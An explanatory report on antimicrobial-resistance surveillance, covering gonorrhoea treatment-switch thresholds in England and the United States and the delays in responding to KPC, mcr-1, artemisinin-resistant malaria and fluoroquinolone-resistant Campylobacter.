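CDC has run the Gonococcal Isolate Surveillance Project (GISP) since 1986. Each month, public clinics in a few dozen American cities send in isolates from the first 25 men they diagnose with urethral gonorrhoea. GISP tested 5,061 isolates in 2017, about 0.9% of that year's reported cases.

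The Gonococcal Resistance to Antimicrobials Surveillance Programme (GRASP) has run in England and Wales since 2000. It collects isolates from consecutive patients, including women, at a network of sexual health clinics from July to September, and records their sexual behaviour and treatment. Merrick, Cole and colleagues (2022) report in *Antimicrobial-resistant gonorrhoea* that it covers about 2% of diagnoses in England.

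Both samples are large enough to show when resistance is near 5%. If the true figure is 5%, GISP's estimate would usually fall between 4.4% and 5.6%, allowing for random error alone. For GRASP, which tested 1,353 isolates in 2018, the range is about 3.8% to 6.2%. Bias is a bigger concern for GISP, which includes no women and no throat infections. CDC warns that GISP's results may not represent all infected Americans.

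GRASP's annual cycle is slow compared with the spread of resistance. Its reports come out about a year after the samples are collected. At the average doubling times that Fingerhuth and colleagues estimated, resistance that was 5% in the samples would have reached about 8% among heterosexual patients and about 17% among men who have sex with men by the time the report came out.

### What each country did

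The table compares four withdrawals. The percentages are shares of isolates in GRASP or GISP.

| Country and drug | When resistance passed 5% | When guidance changed | Latest level before or at the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, ciprofloxacin | By 2002 | 2005 | 22% |
| United States, fluoroquinolones | 2004 | April 2007 | 13.3% in early 2006 |
| England, cefixime | 2009 or 2010 | May 2011 | 6% in 2010 |
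| United States, cefixime | Never | August 2012 | 1.4% at or above the alert value in 2011 |

Doctors welcomed ciprofloxacin and other fluoroquinolone antibiotics for gonorrhoea because a single oral dose worked at every site of infection. When GRASP began in 2000, 80% of patients received ciprofloxacin or a close relative. *Epidemiological Trends of Antibiotic Resistant Gonorrhoea in the United Kingdom* (Whittles, White and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first GRASP report gave resistance as 2%, using a breakpoint of 1 mg/L. With today's much lower breakpoint, it would have been just under 5%. By 2002, resistance was 7% in women, 12% in heterosexual men and 9% in men who have sex with men, even by the older definition, but the drug stayed in the guidelines for another three years.

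Fluoroquinolone resistance in the United States followed a similar course a little later. GISP found it in less than 1% of isolates each year until 2001, then in 2.2% in 2002, 4.1% in 2003, 6.8% in 2004 and 9.4% in 2005, according to the medical news service MDedge. CDC stopped recommending fluoroquinolones for gonorrhoea nationally in April 2007. If resistance had kept growing from early 2006 at its 2002–2005 rate, it would have reached about 20% by then.

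CDC acted sooner than the national average suggests. Before changing its national advice, it had already advised against these drugs in Hawaii in 2000, in California in 2002 and for men who have sex with men throughout the country in 2004. In the letter announcing the national change, CDC (2007) cited a rise in resistance among heterosexual men, from 0.6% in 2001 to 6.7% in early 2006. For them, the change came about a year after the data that justified it. Among men who have sex with men, resistance reached 38% in early 2006, according to *New recommendations out for gonorrhea treatment*.

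CDC also had few treatment options. Spectinomycin, an alternative, had been unavailable in the United States since 2006, so CDC could recommend only cephalosporins, the class that includes cefixime and ceftriaxone. This may help explain why it acted sooner when cefixime began to lose effectiveness.

GRASP started testing for cefixime resistance in 2004, and England began recommending the drug in 2005. GRASP found very little resistance until about 2008. Resistance then rose quickly among men who have sex with men, and reports of treatment failure increased. In May 2011, new guidelines replaced cefixime with 500 mg of injected ceftriaxone and 1 g of oral azithromycin.

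England's resistance figures depend on whether isolates with an MIC of exactly 0.125 mg/L count as resistant. If they do, a third of the isolates from men who have sex with men were resistant in 2010. The European breakpoint counts only isolates above 0.125 mg/L, which lowers the figure to 12% (65 of 543). About a fifth of the isolates therefore had an MIC of exactly 0.125 mg/L. Both figures were well over 5%, so the decision to switch treatment didn't depend on the definition.

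The United States acted much earlier in the rise of resistance. GISP used an alert value of 0.25 mg/L for cefixime, and the usual figures for isolates at or above it are 0.1% in 2006 and 1.4% in 2011. This alert value is equivalent to the European breakpoint, which counts isolates above 0.125 mg/L as resistant, because 0.25 is the next step on the MIC scale. By that common standard, CDC dropped cefixime when resistance was at 1.4%, whereas England waited until it had reached 12% in its worst-affected group.

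CDC called the change a "critical pre-emptive strike". Its researchers feared that continued use of cefixime would select for resistance to the whole cephalosporin class and make ceftriaxone ineffective as well. The 5% rule applies to each drug separately, so it cannot account for that risk. As a precaution, patients had to accept an injection even though a pill would still have cured nearly all of them.

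### Did withdrawing cefixime reduce resistance?

By 2019, the share of American isolates at or above the cefixime alert value had fallen to 0.3%, by the usual GISP figure. In a sample of 5,000, that would be a drop from about 70 isolates to 15, far more than chance would produce. The timing doesn't prove that the policy change caused the drop. The resistant strains might have died out anyway, or the new combination might have cleared them more effectively.

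Whittles, White and Didelot tested the policy explanation for England. Their model has a susceptible and a resistant strain competing among men who have sex with men. Resistance helps the bacterium when a doctor prescribes cefixime, because the treatment often fails and the patient becomes a symptomless carrier. Its disadvantage is that carriers clear the resistant strain sooner. The researchers fitted the model to diagnoses, prescriptions and GRASP results from 2008 to 2014, and estimated that 63% of infections cause symptoms, that cefixime fails in 83% of resistant infections, and that carriers clear the resistant strain 1.8 times as fast as the susceptible one.

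A rough calculation with these estimates shows how much cefixime use would put the two strains on equal terms. Out of 100 people infected with the susceptible strain, 37 become carriers. The resistant strain also produces 37 carriers without any help from treatment. If a share π of patients with symptoms receive cefixime, failed treatment adds another 0.83 × 63 × π, or about 52π. Since these carriers clear the infection 1.8 times as fast, the strains are equal when

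37 + 52π = 1.8 × 37,

which gives a π of about 57%. The full analysis gives 55%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 66%. It also finds that the resistant strain can't sustain itself if fewer than about 31% of patients receive cefixime.

The English record fits this account. Cefixime use peaked in 2008, when about 70% of patients in the data received it and resistance was rising. After the guidelines changed, cefixime use fell sharply, and by 2014 resistance among men who have sex with men was below 1%. The model predicted 4 resistant isolates in GRASP's 2015 sample, and GRASP found 10, within the model's interval of 0 to 13.

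This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the fall in resistance is also the main evidence that resistance makes the bacteria less fit. The model shows that reduced use could have caused the fall, but not that it did. *Projecting the development of antimicrobial resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae* used a different model, which assumed that resistance did not reduce fitness and grew only through treatment. That model missed the 2010 peak altogether. An outbreak of one successful strain could explain both the sudden rise and part of the fall.

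Withdrawing a drug doesn't always reduce resistance to it. In England, 44% of isolates were still resistant to ciprofloxacin in 2020, 15 years after the guidelines dropped it, and in the United States 30% were resistant in 2017, ten years after withdrawal. The policy change probably did contribute to the fall in cefixime resistance in England, because it removed an advantage that the resistant strain seems to have needed. The argument that it did the same in the United States relies on analogy with England. Comparing American clinics that stopped using cefixime at different times would test this better.

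If the English estimates are right, doctors could use cefixime again for about a quarter of patients without starting another resistant epidemic. Whittles, White and Didelot suggest this as a way to relieve the pressure on ceftriaxone. They also warn that further mutations could remove the fitness disadvantage of resistance, so a programme that tried it would have to keep testing. Whittles and colleagues' 2018 review already gives a reason for caution, because the share of isolates with an MIC of at least 0.015 mg/L rose from a third to three-quarters between 2011 and 2015, while cefixime resistance was falling.

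### England's change of 2019

The combination of ceftriaxone and azithromycin was meant to protect ceftriaxone, since a strain would need to resist both drugs to survive. That protection weakens as azithromycin resistance spreads. The share of GRASP isolates with an azithromycin MIC above 0.5 mg/L rose from 4.7% in 2016 to 8.7% in 2020. Figures from before 2015 are not comparable, because GRASP changed its growth medium that year and azithromycin MICs were higher on the new one. In 2019 the British guidelines dropped azithromycin and doubled the dose of ceftriaxone to 1 g.

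Merrick and colleagues suggest that the higher dose may already have helped. The share of isolates with a ceftriaxone MIC above 0.03 mg/L, well below the breakpoint, rose from 0.3% in 2013 to 7.1% in 2018, then fell to 1.4% in 2020. But the pandemic disrupted travel and clinic attendance in 2020, and the guidelines had dropped azithromycin when they raised the dose, so two years of data aren't enough to tell which of these mattered.

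A higher dose can sometimes cure an infection that the laboratory classes as resistant. All three patients with ceftriaxone-resistant gonorrhoea in England in 2019 recovered after 1 g of the drug. The same dose failed in a woman diagnosed in 2018, as did subsequent treatment with gentamicin and azithromycin. She needed three days of intravenous ertapenem, an antibiotic for serious infections.

GRASP would probably have missed these cases. Merrick and colleagues count seven patients with ceftriaxone-resistant infections in England from the first failure of the combination to the end of 2020. If GRASP samples 2% of diagnoses, it would have about a 13% chance of including any of the seven. The programme can measure whether resistance has reached 5%, but it is poorly suited to finding the first few cases. To find those, England relies on clinicians who report treatment failures and laboratories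 that send suspicious isolates to the national reference laboratory.

Laboratories do not report every suspected case through that second channel. Since 2014 a separate system has collected routine laboratory results every week. In 2020 it recorded 42 isolates with suspected ceftriaxone resistance, but laboratories had sent only seven of them for confirmation. None of the seven proved resistant, and most of the suspected cases turned out to be data-entry errors. Health officials now check the system weekly and contact the laboratory about each suspected case, but Merrick and colleagues accept that England may have missed some real cases.

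Early detection also doesn't guarantee containment. After an outbreak of gonorrhoea with very high azithromycin resistance in northern England in 2015, officials issued a national alert and clinics tried to trace patients' partners. The clinics could confirm that 35% of the partners named by heterosexual patients had been reached and tested, but could not confirm this for any of the partners named by men who have sex with men. The strain spread nationally, and the reference laboratory confirmed 245 cases with this level of resistance in 2019.

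### Would a different rule work better?

There is little evidence that 5% is the right threshold. With a lower threshold, more patients get a drug that works and fewer remain infectious after a failed treatment, but replacement drugs come into general use sooner, so resistance to them can develop earlier.

*Adaptive guidelines for the treatment of gonorrhea* (Yaesoubi, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) simulates this trade-off over 50 years among American men who have sex with men. Two hypothetical drugs, A and B, can serve as first-line treatments, and drug M is the last resort. Doctors begin with A and use B when A fails. Once resistance to A crosses the threshold, B becomes the first-line treatment and M its backup. Once resistance to B crosses the threshold too, every patient gets M. Treatment occasionally creates resistance, and resistant strains at first spread less easily than susceptible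 ones. The model is calibrated to American estimates of gonorrhoea prevalence, the number of cases clinics report and the number with symptoms.

The useful life of A and B is the sum, over the years, of the share of successful treatments that used either drug. A year in which A and B account for 60% of cures adds 0.6 years. The table shows how much useful life each policy added, compared with an annual review with a 5% threshold, without causing more cases.

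| Policy | Isolates tested a year | Added useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence alone, reviewed quarterly | 5,000 | 0.82 years |
| Prevalence or yearly rise, reviewed annually | 5,000 | 0.83 years |
| Prevalence or rise, reviewed quarterly | 10,000 | 0.94 years |

The policy in the second row replaces a drug when resistance exceeds 10.1%, or when it has risen by more than 1.6 percentage points in a year. (The abstract describes this policy as quarterly, but the methods and results say it is annual.) Combining quarterly reviews with the trend rule adds little beyond what either achieves alone, probably because both catch a fast rise sooner.

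The trend rule treats fast-rising resistance differently from slow-rising resistance. Suppose resistance to one drug has risen from 2% to 4% in a year, and resistance to another from 5.5% to 6%. The 5% rule keeps the first drug and drops the second. The trend rule does the opposite, which makes sense if resistance to the first drug is about to rise sharply and resistance to the second may take years to reach 10%.

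In the US data, the trend rule would have led to dropping fluoroquinolones based on the 2003 figures, when resistance rose by 1.9 percentage points to 4.1%. The 5% rule would have led to the same change based on the 2004 figures. Neither rule would have removed cefixime, because the share of isolates at the alert value rose by only 1.3 percentage points in five years. CDC decided to remove it because of the threat to ceftriaxone, and the model does not include that kind of link between drugs.

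The trend rule also needs a large sample. If true resistance stays at 8%, a programme that tests 5,000 isolates a year will almost never record a rise of more than 1.6 percentage points by chance. A programme the size of GRASP would record one about 6% of the time and might abandon a good drug unnecessarily.

### Local thresholds

The national average hides large differences between sites. In 2017, 30% of GISP isolates resisted ciprofloxacin, but the figure at individual sites ranged from 2.5% to 56%. *Evaluating spatially adaptive guidelines for the treatment of gonorrhea*, a 2022 study by much the same team, used a similar model to test whether 16 American metropolitan areas would do better if each applied the 5% rule to its own results. In the model, local decisions prevented 200 cases a year per 100,000 men who have sex with men, from a base of about 5,500, and added 0.75 years of useful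 drug life. A higher local threshold added 2.67 years with no increase in cases.

These gains are larger than those from changing the national rule, but local samples are small. With 200 isolates a year, an area whose true resistance is 5% could easily report 2.7% or 9%. Quadrupling the sample narrows that range to 3.7–6.7%. If all 16 areas had a true prevalence of 3% and tested 200 isolates each, there would be nearly an even chance each year that at least one would cross 5% through sampling error and drop a drug that still worked.

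The model also assumes that nobody carries gonorrhoea from one area to another. Travel would weaken the benefit, since a city still using the old drug would keep receiving resistant strains from cities that had dropped it. Doctors would also have to follow a local guideline that might change when the neighbouring city's didn't. Still, local guidelines have a precedent, since CDC had already made exceptions for Hawaii and California in its advice on fluoroquinolones.

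### Why the exact threshold may matter little

In *Assessing thresholds of resistance prevalence*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) examined how different thresholds would affect costs and patients' health. Their model again simulates 50 years of gonorrhoea among American men who have sex with men, but it divides the men into three groups by sexual activity. Drug A stands for ceftriaxone, B for a future drug of similar price and quality, and M for ertapenem. The model assigns each infection, treatment and complication a cost in dollars and a loss in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), a measure that combines length of life with health. To compare policies, the researchers converted dollars into QALYs at $50,000 each and discounted future costs and benefits by 3% a year.

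Cases, treatment failures, costs and lost QALYs were much the same at any threshold from 1% to 10%. A lower threshold did somewhat better if a new antibiotic was due in year 30. If laboratories could also test susceptibility before clinicians retreated patients whose first treatment had failed, a threshold of 1–2% was best, though the improvement was still small. The new antibiotic made a much larger difference than the choice of threshold.

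Resistance often grows so fast that the choice of threshold has little effect on when treatment changes. With the average doubling time of six months that Fingerhuth and colleagues found in men who have sex with men, resistance rises from 1% to 10% in about 1.7 years. The choice of threshold therefore moves each switch by less than two years out of 50. The effect would be larger if resistance spread slowly.

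Yaesoubi and colleagues' gain of 0.83 years is compatible with this result. They looked for policies that would extend drug life without changing the number of cases, so a study that mainly measures cases and their consequences should find little difference. The gain is about 80 more successful treatments with A or B each year per 100,000 men, compared with roughly 5,200 reported cases. They also estimated that gaining a year of drug life by raising the 5% threshold would cause only about 15 extra cases a year per 100,000. Yin and colleagues varied the threshold but didn't test a trend rule or quarterly reviews, the two changes that produced the gains in the earlier study.

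Yaesoubi and colleagues also give each year of a drug's useful life the same weight, whenever it comes. Yin and colleagues discount future benefits, so a benefit in year 30 counts for about 41% of the same benefit today, and they don't count any effectiveness a drug still has after year 50. Someone who worries mainly about running out of antibiotics has reason to prefer Yaesoubi and colleagues' measure.

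Neither study covers the delays that occurred with fluoroquinolones. England in effect used a threshold of 22% and the United States one of 13% or more, both above the 1–10% range that Yin and colleagues found harmless. A health authority may therefore gain more by acting promptly on whatever threshold it has than by choosing a better one. This conclusion is tentative because Yaesoubi worked on both models, and both assume that all doctors follow the guidelines, although studies of American practice put adherence at about 80%.

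### Ceftriaxone and its possible successors

The United States also stopped recommending the combination in 2020, so ceftriaxone is now the main first-line drug in both countries. Resistance among GISP isolates stayed around 0.2% from 2016 to 2020, and the global figure in GLASS was 0.3% in 2023. But in November 2025, WHO reported that resistance in its enhanced gonorrhoea programme, which covers a small group of countries, had risen from 0.8% in 2022 to 5% in 2024. Some of the rise may be due to changes in which countries took part, but the latest figure is at the switch threshold.

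Forecasts of resistance in England depend heavily on whether they use MICs. *Projecting the development of antimicrobial resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae* fitted two models to GRASP data up to 2018. One counted only resistant isolates, of which there had been only one, and gave an 18.6% chance that resistance would reach 5% among men who have sex with men by 2030. The other modelled the gradual rise in MICs below the breakpoint and projected 19.6% resistance in the same group by 2030, with an interval from 2.6% to 54.4%. The second model uses far more of the data but assumes that MICs will keep rising, and the rise had at least paused by 2020.

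Doctors now have more alternatives than in either of those forecasts. In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration approved two oral drugs for gonorrhoea, zoliflodacin and gepotidacin, both of which Yaesoubi and colleagues had named as candidates for their drug B. In Yin and colleagues' model, a better supply of new drugs favours a lower threshold for changing treatment, so the approvals strengthen the case for replacing ceftriaxone before resistance reaches 5%.

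GRASP began testing cefixime a year before the guidelines recommended the drug, so it had a baseline when resistance appeared. This is a useful precedent for zoliflodacin and gepotidacin. A programme that waits until these drugs are in wide use would have no baseline for judging whether the first high MICs it found were new.

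## Four cases from first resistant isolate to response

Few kinds of resistance have a written threshold like the one for gonorrhoea, so there is usually no set point at which someone should have acted. The five dates can still show how long each step took. In the four cases below, which involve hospital bacteria, farm bacteria and malaria, much of the delay came after laboratories had found the resistance.

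### KPC: from North Carolina to a national campaign in Israel

In 1996 a North Carolina hospital isolated a strain of *Klebsiella pneumoniae* that resisted the last-resort carbapenems, and CDC received it through ICARE, a surveillance project for intensive-care units. In *Novel Carbapenem-Hydrolyzing b-Lactamase, KPC-1, from a Carbapenem-Resistant Strain of Klebsiella pneumoniae*, Yigit, Queenan and colleagues (2001) traced the resistance to an enzyme they named KPC. Its gene was on a plasmid, a loop of DNA separate from the chromosome. When the researchers put the plasmid into a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, the strain's imipenem MIC rose from 0.25 mg/L or less to 8 mg/L.

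The KPC isolate dates from 1996, which later accounts, including *Clinical epidemiology of the global expansion of Klebsiella pneumoniae carbapenemases* (Munoz-Price, Poirel and colleagues, 2013), often give as the year scientists identified KPC. The journal received Yigit and colleagues' paper about four years later, in September 2000, and published it in April 2001, after seven months of review and production. Yigit and colleagues don't say when they first noticed the resistance, so it is unclear how much of the four years they spent detecting it and how much confirming it.

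Meanwhile, KPC was already in New York City, where hospitals had positive isolates from 1997 to 2001. In the year before the paper came out, one hospital there found carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* in 24 intensive-care patients. The paper reported, reassuringly, that the plasmid didn't pass to other bacteria when the researchers grew them together, but the gene later spread on other plasmids that do move between bacteria.

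The United States took longer to respond to the enzyme than to describe it. Health departments in the first affected states wrote their own guidance, and CDC issued national recommendations in 2009, eight years after the description was published. By 2013, laboratories had found KPC in 39 states and Puerto Rico. The delay is partly understandable because, for several years, most reports came from the Northeast. Even in early 2012, fewer than 5% of short-stay hospitals reported an infection with carbapenem-resistant bacteria of this family. But the low numbers were also a reason to act, since containment was still feasible.

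Israel acted sooner after its epidemic began. KPC had been there for some time before that. In 2008, French researchers found it in stored isolates from a patient whom an Israeli hospital had transferred in 2002. Leavitt, Navon-Venezia and colleagues saw a sharp increase at Tel Aviv Medical Center between 2004 and 2006, and 60% of their isolates belonged to one clone. According to Munoz-Price and colleagues, an epidemic strain that probably came from the United States began to spread through Israeli hospitals in late 2005. Individual hospitals tried to stop it in 2006 and failed. Monthly incidence peaked in early 2007 at 41.9 new cases per 100,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day).

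That year the health ministry began a national intervention to identify carriers and keep them from passing the bacteria on. By mid-2008 the incidence had fallen 79% from its peak, to about 9 per 100,000 patient-days. An outbreak can decline by itself after a peak, so the fall alone is weak evidence that the intervention worked. But in Italy, which took few national measures, carbapenem resistance in *K. pneumoniae* from bloodstream infections rose from 1–2% in 2006–09 to 30% in 2011. In Greece, KPC reached most acute-care hospitals within two years of the first reports.

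Later Israeli data support the same conclusion. *Trends in antimicrobial resistance in Israel, 2014–2017* found that resistance was generally about as common as in southern Europe, but carbapenem resistance in *K. pneumoniae* was markedly lower. If Israeli doctors had simply prescribed more carefully, other kinds of resistance should have been lower too. The campaign was also easier because these bacteria were rare outside hospitals and care homes, so the ministry knew where to look for carriers. Care homes still held a large reservoir, and the ministry later extended its measures to them. It also made screening of high-risk hospital patients compulsory.

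Early detection didn't lead to containment in Greater Manchester. Britain's reference laboratory confirmed five KPC isolates in 2008, 13 in 2009, 231 in 2010 and 368 in 2011. After 2009, 93% of the isolates came from the Manchester area. The increase was mainly due to a plasmid that moved between strains and species, which probably made it harder to tell which patients belonged to the outbreak. Munoz-Price and colleagues describe the attempts at control as unsuccessful.

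Controlling KPC also doesn't stop other enzymes with the same effect from spreading. In New York City, CDC counted 58 cases of carbapenem-resistant bacteria with the enzyme NDM in 2019 and 388 in 2024, when NDM cases outnumbered KPC cases. Nationally, NDM infections rose by more than 460% between 2019 and 2023, according to CDC (2025).

### *mcr-1*: thirty years unseen, then a quick ban

Until 2015, the known kinds of resistance to colistin, another last-resort antibiotic, came from chromosomal mutations, which bacteria pass only to their descendants. In November 2015, researchers in China described *mcr-1*, a colistin resistance gene on a plasmid that bacteria can pass to one another.

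Other laboratories then looked for the gene in bacteria they had kept. *Illustrative examples of probable transfer of resistance determinants from food animals* lists three *E. coli* isolates from Chinese chickens in the 1980s as the earliest known finds. The earliest from a person was in *Shigella* from a child in hospital in Vietnam in 2008. *An overview of colistin resistance, mobilized colistin resistance genes dissemination, global responses* mentions another find in poultry samples from 2010. *mcr-1* had therefore existed for about 30 years before anyone recognised it. Researchers have since found it in people in some 30 countries and territories.

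A shortage of samples doesn't explain this. In *High Prevalence of Colistin Resistance and mcr-1 Gene in Escherichia coli*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2017) tested 4,438 isolates from Chinese food animals, which other scientists could in principle have tested years earlier. In 2013–2014, 24.1% of the isolates from pigs on farms resisted colistin. By the formula given earlier, testing eleven of these would have given a 95% chance of finding a resistant one. Hospitals would have needed to test far more. In *Clinical Impact of Colistin Banning in Food Animal on mcr-1-Positive Enterobacteriaceae*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022) found the mcr-1 gene in 171 of 15,742 *E. coli* isolates (1.1%) from Beijing patients between 2009 and 2019. At that rate, a 95% chance of finding the gene requires about 275 isolates.

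To find the new threat, somebody had to ask why so many farm bacteria resisted colistin and then test whether the bacteria could pass the resistance on. Neither a high MIC nor a DNA test for known genes could have revealed the threat.

The response was much faster. China banned colistin as a growth promoter in animal feed from April 2017, about 17 months after the first report. One reason may be that giving up a growth promoter, unlike giving up a treatment, leaves no sick animal without medicine. But the gene had spread around the world by then, so the ban could only make it less common.

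The colistin ban probably reduced the prevalence of *mcr-1*. *Occurrence and Molecular Characteristics of Mcr-1-Positive Escherichia coli from Healthy Meat Ducks* reports the gene in 9 of 120 isolates (7.5%) from ducks in Shandong in the winter after the ban, compared with about 15–30% in earlier studies of poultry and pigs. The comparison is rough because the animals differ, and the true figure for the ducks could be between 4% and 14%. Mei, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Low prevalence of mcr-1 in Escherichia coli from food-producing animals*, also report a noticeable fall after the ban in both animals and people.

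### Artemisinin: five years of suspicion

The standard treatment for falciparum malaria, the most dangerous kind, combines a fast-acting artemisinin drug with a longer-acting partner. Cambodia adopted one such combination, artesunate and mefloquine, in 2000. Resistance to artemisinin is usually partial, meaning the drug clears the parasites more slowly and leaves more for the partner drug to kill. Patients may still recover if the partner drug works, so the resistance is easy to miss.

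Within a few years, malaria staff in western Cambodia noticed that patients often fell ill again, especially in Pailin, a province on the Thai border. *Prevalence of K13 mutation and Day-3 positive parasitaemia* describes separate studies in Pailin and just across the border that found treatment failures in 2002–2003. People suspected artemisinin resistance, but a formal study didn't begin until 2008. Mefloquine resistance was already entrenched in the area and was another plausible explanation for the failures.

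Meanwhile, the evidence grew stronger. *Efficacy of three anti-malarial regimens for uncomplicated Plasmodium falciparum malaria in Cambodia* describes a common warning sign of artemisinin resistance: at least 10% of patients still have parasites in their blood on the third day. In Pailin, that share rose from 10% in 2004 to 55% in 2008. The 2004 result already met this criterion, but it would be unfair to blame people at the time for not applying a rule that became standard later.

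Genetic evidence later pointed to an even earlier date. In 2014, according to *Plasmodium falciparum Kelch 13 mutations and treatment response in patients*, researchers linked artemisinin resistance to mutations in a parasite gene called *kelch13*. They could then test old samples for these mutations. *Understanding the global rise of artemisinin resistance*, a 2025 review covering more than 100,000 samples, reports that a high proportion of Southeast Asian samples carried such mutations by 2006. Talundzic, Okoth and colleagues (2015), in *Selection and Spread of Artemisinin-Resistant Alleles in Thailand*, studied 417 Thai samples from 2007 and concluded that resistant variants were spreading before the global containment campaign.

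WHO launched its global containment plan in January 2011. By then it was too late for most of Cambodia, where nearly every parasite outside the east had carried a *kelch13* mutation since 2010. Nobody could have known this in 2011, because the genetic marker was not identified until three years later. Health workers had to count parasites in patients instead, which is slow and shows only roughly how far resistance has spread.

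Changing the drug also took time. Cambodia adopted dihydroartemisinin–piperaquine in its guidelines in 2010 but did not deploy it nationwide until 2012. The new combination also contained an artemisinin, so where parasites resisted artemisinin, the treatment depended heavily on piperaquine. The parasites soon became resistant to piperaquine too. By 2013, according to *Evolution and expansion of multidrug-resistant malaria in southeast Asia*, the combination was failing in 46% of patients treated in western Cambodia. Pailin switched to atovaquone–proguanil during 2013–2014.

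The first published reports of this second wave of resistance came in 2013. To find out how the wave had started, Amato, Pearson and colleagues (2018), in *Origins of the current outbreak of multidrug-resistant malaria in southeast Asia*, studied 464 samples collected in western Cambodia from 2007 onwards. Stored samples made the study possible, but its findings came long after patients had needed a better drug.

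Even perfect containment in western Cambodia wouldn't have stopped resistance from evolving elsewhere. The most common Cambodian mutation arose at least twice in different places, and a different mutation dominates on the border between Myanmar and China. The 2025 review reports several resistance mutations in parts of Africa, including the east and northeast. If they arose there independently, the Asian campaign couldn't have prevented them, though it may still have kept some Asian strains from spreading further. Resistance could have far more serious consequences in Africa, where most malaria deaths occur.

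### Campylobacter: five years from proposal to withdrawal

*Campylobacter* causes food poisoning, and chicken is a common source. American doctors have used fluoroquinolones for intestinal infections since 1986. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two fluoroquinolones for chickens and turkeys, sarafloxacin in 1995 and enrofloxacin in 1996. *Antimicrobial Resistance among Campylobacter Strains, United States, 1997–2001* explains that farmers typically put the drug in the drinking water of a whole poultry house, often holding more than 20,000 birds, so healthy birds received it too.

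The country could follow the effects through the National Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring System (NARMS), which the FDA, CDC and Department of Agriculture had set up in 1996 to test gut bacteria from people and animals, and which later added meat from shops. *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion on measures to reduce the need*, a European report on antibiotics in farming, describes a rise in fluoroquinolone resistance among human *Campylobacter* isolates in the late 1990s, soon after the approvals. Resistance had also risen after approval in several other countries, and it developed quickly in an experiment when researchers gave the drugs to infected chickens.

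In 2000 the FDA proposed withdrawing its approval of enrofloxacin for poultry, and the drug's maker, Bayer, contested the proposal. A judge ordered the withdrawal in an initial decision, but in 2004 Bayer filed objections that the head of the FDA had to settle. The approval ended in September 2005.

Even specialists disagreed about the drug's regulatory status. Iovine and Blaser (2004), in *Antimicrobial Resistance in Campylobacter*, wrote that the FDA had withdrawn the drug and that the decision was under appeal. Cox, Copeland and colleagues (2005), in a letter of the same title with co-authors from Bayer, replied that the approval still stood. They also denied that anyone had identified poultry as an important source of resistant infections in people.

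Bayer had an obvious interest, but the objection raised a real difficulty. Monitoring can show that resistance rose after the approvals, and the experiment shows that the drugs can produce it in chickens, but neither shows what share of resistant human infections came from poultry. People can also pick up resistant infections abroad, or their infections can become resistant during treatment. Data on each farm's use of the drugs would have helped, but neither manufacturers nor farmers had to report it.

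The delay did harm whichever side was right about the share. An industry group estimated that farmers gave fluoroquinolones to 1–2% of the roughly 8 billion broiler chickens slaughtered each year. At that rate, they would have treated 400–800 million birds in the five years between the proposal and the withdrawal. Actual use was probably lower, because two large poultry companies pledged in February 2002 to stop treating whole flocks with the drugs.

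The pledge didn't quickly remove the resistant bacteria. Price, Johnson and colleagues (2005) began testing the companies' chicken a year later. *Fluoroquinolone-Resistant Campylobacter Isolates from Conventional and Antibiotic-Free Chicken Products* reports resistant *Campylobacter* on 43% of one brand's products and 96% of the other's. These figures aren't comparable with NARMS percentages, because they count products with any resistant bacteria and the researchers used methods designed to find them. The odds of a product carrying resistant bacteria were still significantly higher for these brands than for producers that said they used no antibiotics.

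The same group bought chicken from Baltimore supermarkets in 2004 and again in 2006, after the ban. According to the summary in Spivey's *Resisting Arrest* (2007), bacteria from the conventional brands were more often resistant in both years. For *The Persistence of Fluoroquinolone-Resistant Campylobacter in Poultry Production* (2007), Price, Lackey and colleagues had to rely on the companies' announcements that they had stopped using the drugs. Some use may have continued, or the resistant bacteria may survive well without the drug.

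The European report favours the second explanation. In 2013, eight years after the ban, 24% of *Campylobacter* isolates from slaughtered American chickens were still resistant, with no sign of a decline. In shop chicken, 11% of isolates were resistant, the lowest level recorded for that source. Fluoroquinolone resistance has also persisted in gonorrhoea long after doctors stopped using the drugs to treat it. Where resistance lasts like this, withdrawing the drug can't undo the damage caused by a slow decision.

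### Where the time went

The table puts the dates side by side. Several are only limits, because the records don't allow anything more precise.

| Date | KPC | *mcr-1* | Artemisinin-resistant malaria | Resistant *Campylobacter*, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First resistant case | 1996 or earlier | 1980s or earlier | 2006 or earlier | Unknown |
| First detection | Between 1996 and 2000 | By 2015 | Suspected from 2002–2003 | By the late 1990s |
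| Confirmation | By September 2000 | By 2015 | 2008 | By the late 1990s |
| Publication | April 2001 | November 2015 | From 2008 | By 2000 |
| Response | Israel 2007; US national guidance 2009 | China's feed ban, April 2017 | WHO plan 2011; new drug across Cambodia 2012 | Proposal 2000; withdrawal September 2005 |
| Longest step | Deciding: eight years in the US | Seeing: about 30 years | Confirming: five to six years | Deciding: about five years |

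Carrying out the decision was not the longest step in any of the four cases, although Cambodia took about two years to move from new guidelines to nationwide use. Collecting more samples would have done little to shorten the longest steps. Shortening the delay with *mcr-1* would have required a different test, and shortening the one in Cambodia would have required a proper study of patients whom doctors already knew about. In the two American cases, officials had the evidence but were slow to act on it or had to defend it in a legal dispute.

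### Missing successes and missing comparisons

These four cases are well documented largely because the resistance became serious. Suppose 20 new kinds of resistance reach a country. Early alerts stop 12 of them, three die out by themselves, and five spread. The five may be the subject of hundreds of papers, while each of the other 15 gets a line in a bulletin. Someone who judges surveillance by the papers will think it nearly always fails, while someone who counts every alert without later spread as a success will credit it with 15, including the three that died out by themselves.

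Some apparent successes are recorded. The KPC strain that caused Israel's epidemic repeatedly entered Britain without starting a substantial outbreak, which Munoz-Price and colleagues' review mentions in one sentence. In Ireland, a 2011 outbreak affected ten patients at one hospital and one at another. A national survey that June tested 760 samples from intensive-care patients in 35 hospitals and found no carriers of KPC-positive *K. pneumoniae*, which suggests a prevalence below about 0.4% in such units. Infection control may have stopped the spread in both countries, but it could also have been chance.

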